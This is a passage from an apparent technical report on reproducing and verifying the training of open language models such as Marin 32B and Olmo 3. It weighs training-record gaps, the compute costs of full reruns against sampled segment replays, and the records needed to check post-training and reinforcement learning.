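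| 72,233 | New limit on the size of each update, later switched off by accident for a few thousand steps |
| 80,000 | New architecture, starting from the old model's weights |
| 160,000 | Final phase begins, with a new shuffle and different mathematics data |
| About 174,000 | Python code added to the data |

The record also covers work that Marin discarded. At step 80,000, Marin tried rebuilding the optimiser state and then changing the optimiser, before deciding on the new architecture. It completed the final phase once, found that test questions had leaked into the training data, and returned to step 160,000. A verifier has to follow the branch that led to the release and repeat the change of architecture separately, because no training step turns the old model into the new one.

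The retrospective gives only approximate step numbers, so to replay the run, the verifier would have to find the exact steps in the logs, including those where the update limit was accidentally off.

As a safeguard, Marin's training program skipped any update whose size was more than two standard deviations above the recent 128-step average, so a verifier needs that history as well as the usual optimiser state. If an update is almost exactly at the limit, a rounding difference could make an honest replay skip a step that the publisher applied.

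Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) claims that anyone can retrace or reproduce the training, and Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call the project fully reproducible. The records let a verifier retrace the decisions, but reproducing the weights would also require both generations of TPU and the right software for each phase.

Olmo 3's training also departed from its original plan. Ettinger and colleagues scheduled the 7-billion-weight model's learning rate to fall over 5 trillion tokens, then stretched the second half of the schedule to reach 5.93 trillion. They stopped training the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, although its schedule ran to 5.93 trillion. A verifier who ran either original schedule to the end would not reproduce the released model.

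No outside group appears to have published a bit-for-bit replay of any model in the comparison table. Chang and colleagues came closest with two full reruns, but these did not match the original.

### What a rerun costs

A common rule puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per weight per token. For Olmo 3 32B, with 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, that is

$$C = 6 \times (32 \times 10^9) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.06 \times 10^{24}$$

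Ettinger and colleagues report that training used about 41 per cent of their H100 GPUs' peak speed of roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. At that rate, one GPU would need about 715,000 hours to rerun this stage. The rerun would cost $1.4 million at their price of $2 an hour.

The actual run used more, about 977,000 GPU-hours (9.5 days on 512 GPUs and 35 days on 1,024), which would cost $1.95 million. At the reported speed of 1,960 tokens a second per GPU, uninterrupted training would have taken 779,000 GPU-hours. The other 198,000 probably went mostly to crashes, restarts and other periods below full speed.

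Replaying a random 1 per cent of the segments would cost $14,000 by the rule, or about $20,000 at the pace of the actual run. Many organisations could afford that, but if only one segment had been altered, the sample would have just a 1 per cent chance of including it.

Building a null distribution takes far more compute, because each honest rerun needs the full amount. The next table uses the actual pace and the rank test described earlier.

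| Full reruns | Smallest possible p-value | Cost | Time on 1,024 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2 million | 40 days |
| 5 | 17% | $10 million | 200 days |
| 19 | 5% | $37 million | 2 years |
| 99 | 1% | $193 million | 11 years |

Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the whole project, including later training and evaluation, at $2.75 million. A verifier with the same budget could rerun the main stage once, and a rank test with one rerun can't give a convincing result. For a model this size, replaying segments is the only one of these checks that costs about as much as the original training or less.

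A verifier could retrain small models many times. According to Ai2, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day on one server with eight B300 GPUs. Training the largest, with 2.7 billion weights, takes about a week on 16 such servers. In that week, the 16 servers could pretrain the smallest model about 112 times. That is enough to get a p-value below 1 per cent and to run tests with planted edits, but the results would apply only to that model and recipe.

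### Training after the main stage

Developers usually put a model through several shorter stages after pretraining, and these are harder to describe as a single chain of steps. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues ran the second stage twice in parallel, with 100 billion tokens each time, and merged the results. A verifier has to replay both runs and then repeat the merge. If the merge is a plain average of the two models, it halves the length of an edit made to only one of them.

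In the next stages, the developers choose among finished runs. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the model on example answers at four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. A verifier could replay only the selected run in about 9,200 GPU-hours, a quarter of what the search used. That would establish how the selected model was produced, but the verifier would also need the other three runs to check the choice.

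Checkpoints in these stages can be closely spaced. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists releases of the OLMo 2 7B Instruct model every 60 steps up to step 360. *Apertus 1.5* offers a separate set of weights for each later stage, and its data include the candidate answers and the preference pairs made from them. A verifier can use those pairs to repeat the preference training without generating or ranking the answers again.

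Reinforcement learning needs a fuller record, because a verifier cannot count on generating the same answers again. Besides the prompts and the reward rule, the publisher would have to save every answer, its reward and the version of the model that generated it. For Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Repeating even this extension would take about 113,000 GPU-hours and cost about $226,000.

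Generated text is now used in pretraining too. Xing reports that the K2 Horizon pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it. A verifier can replay training on the published text without knowing how it was generated. To check that the declared pipelines produced it, the verifier would also have to repeat the generation with the original models, prompts and random choices.
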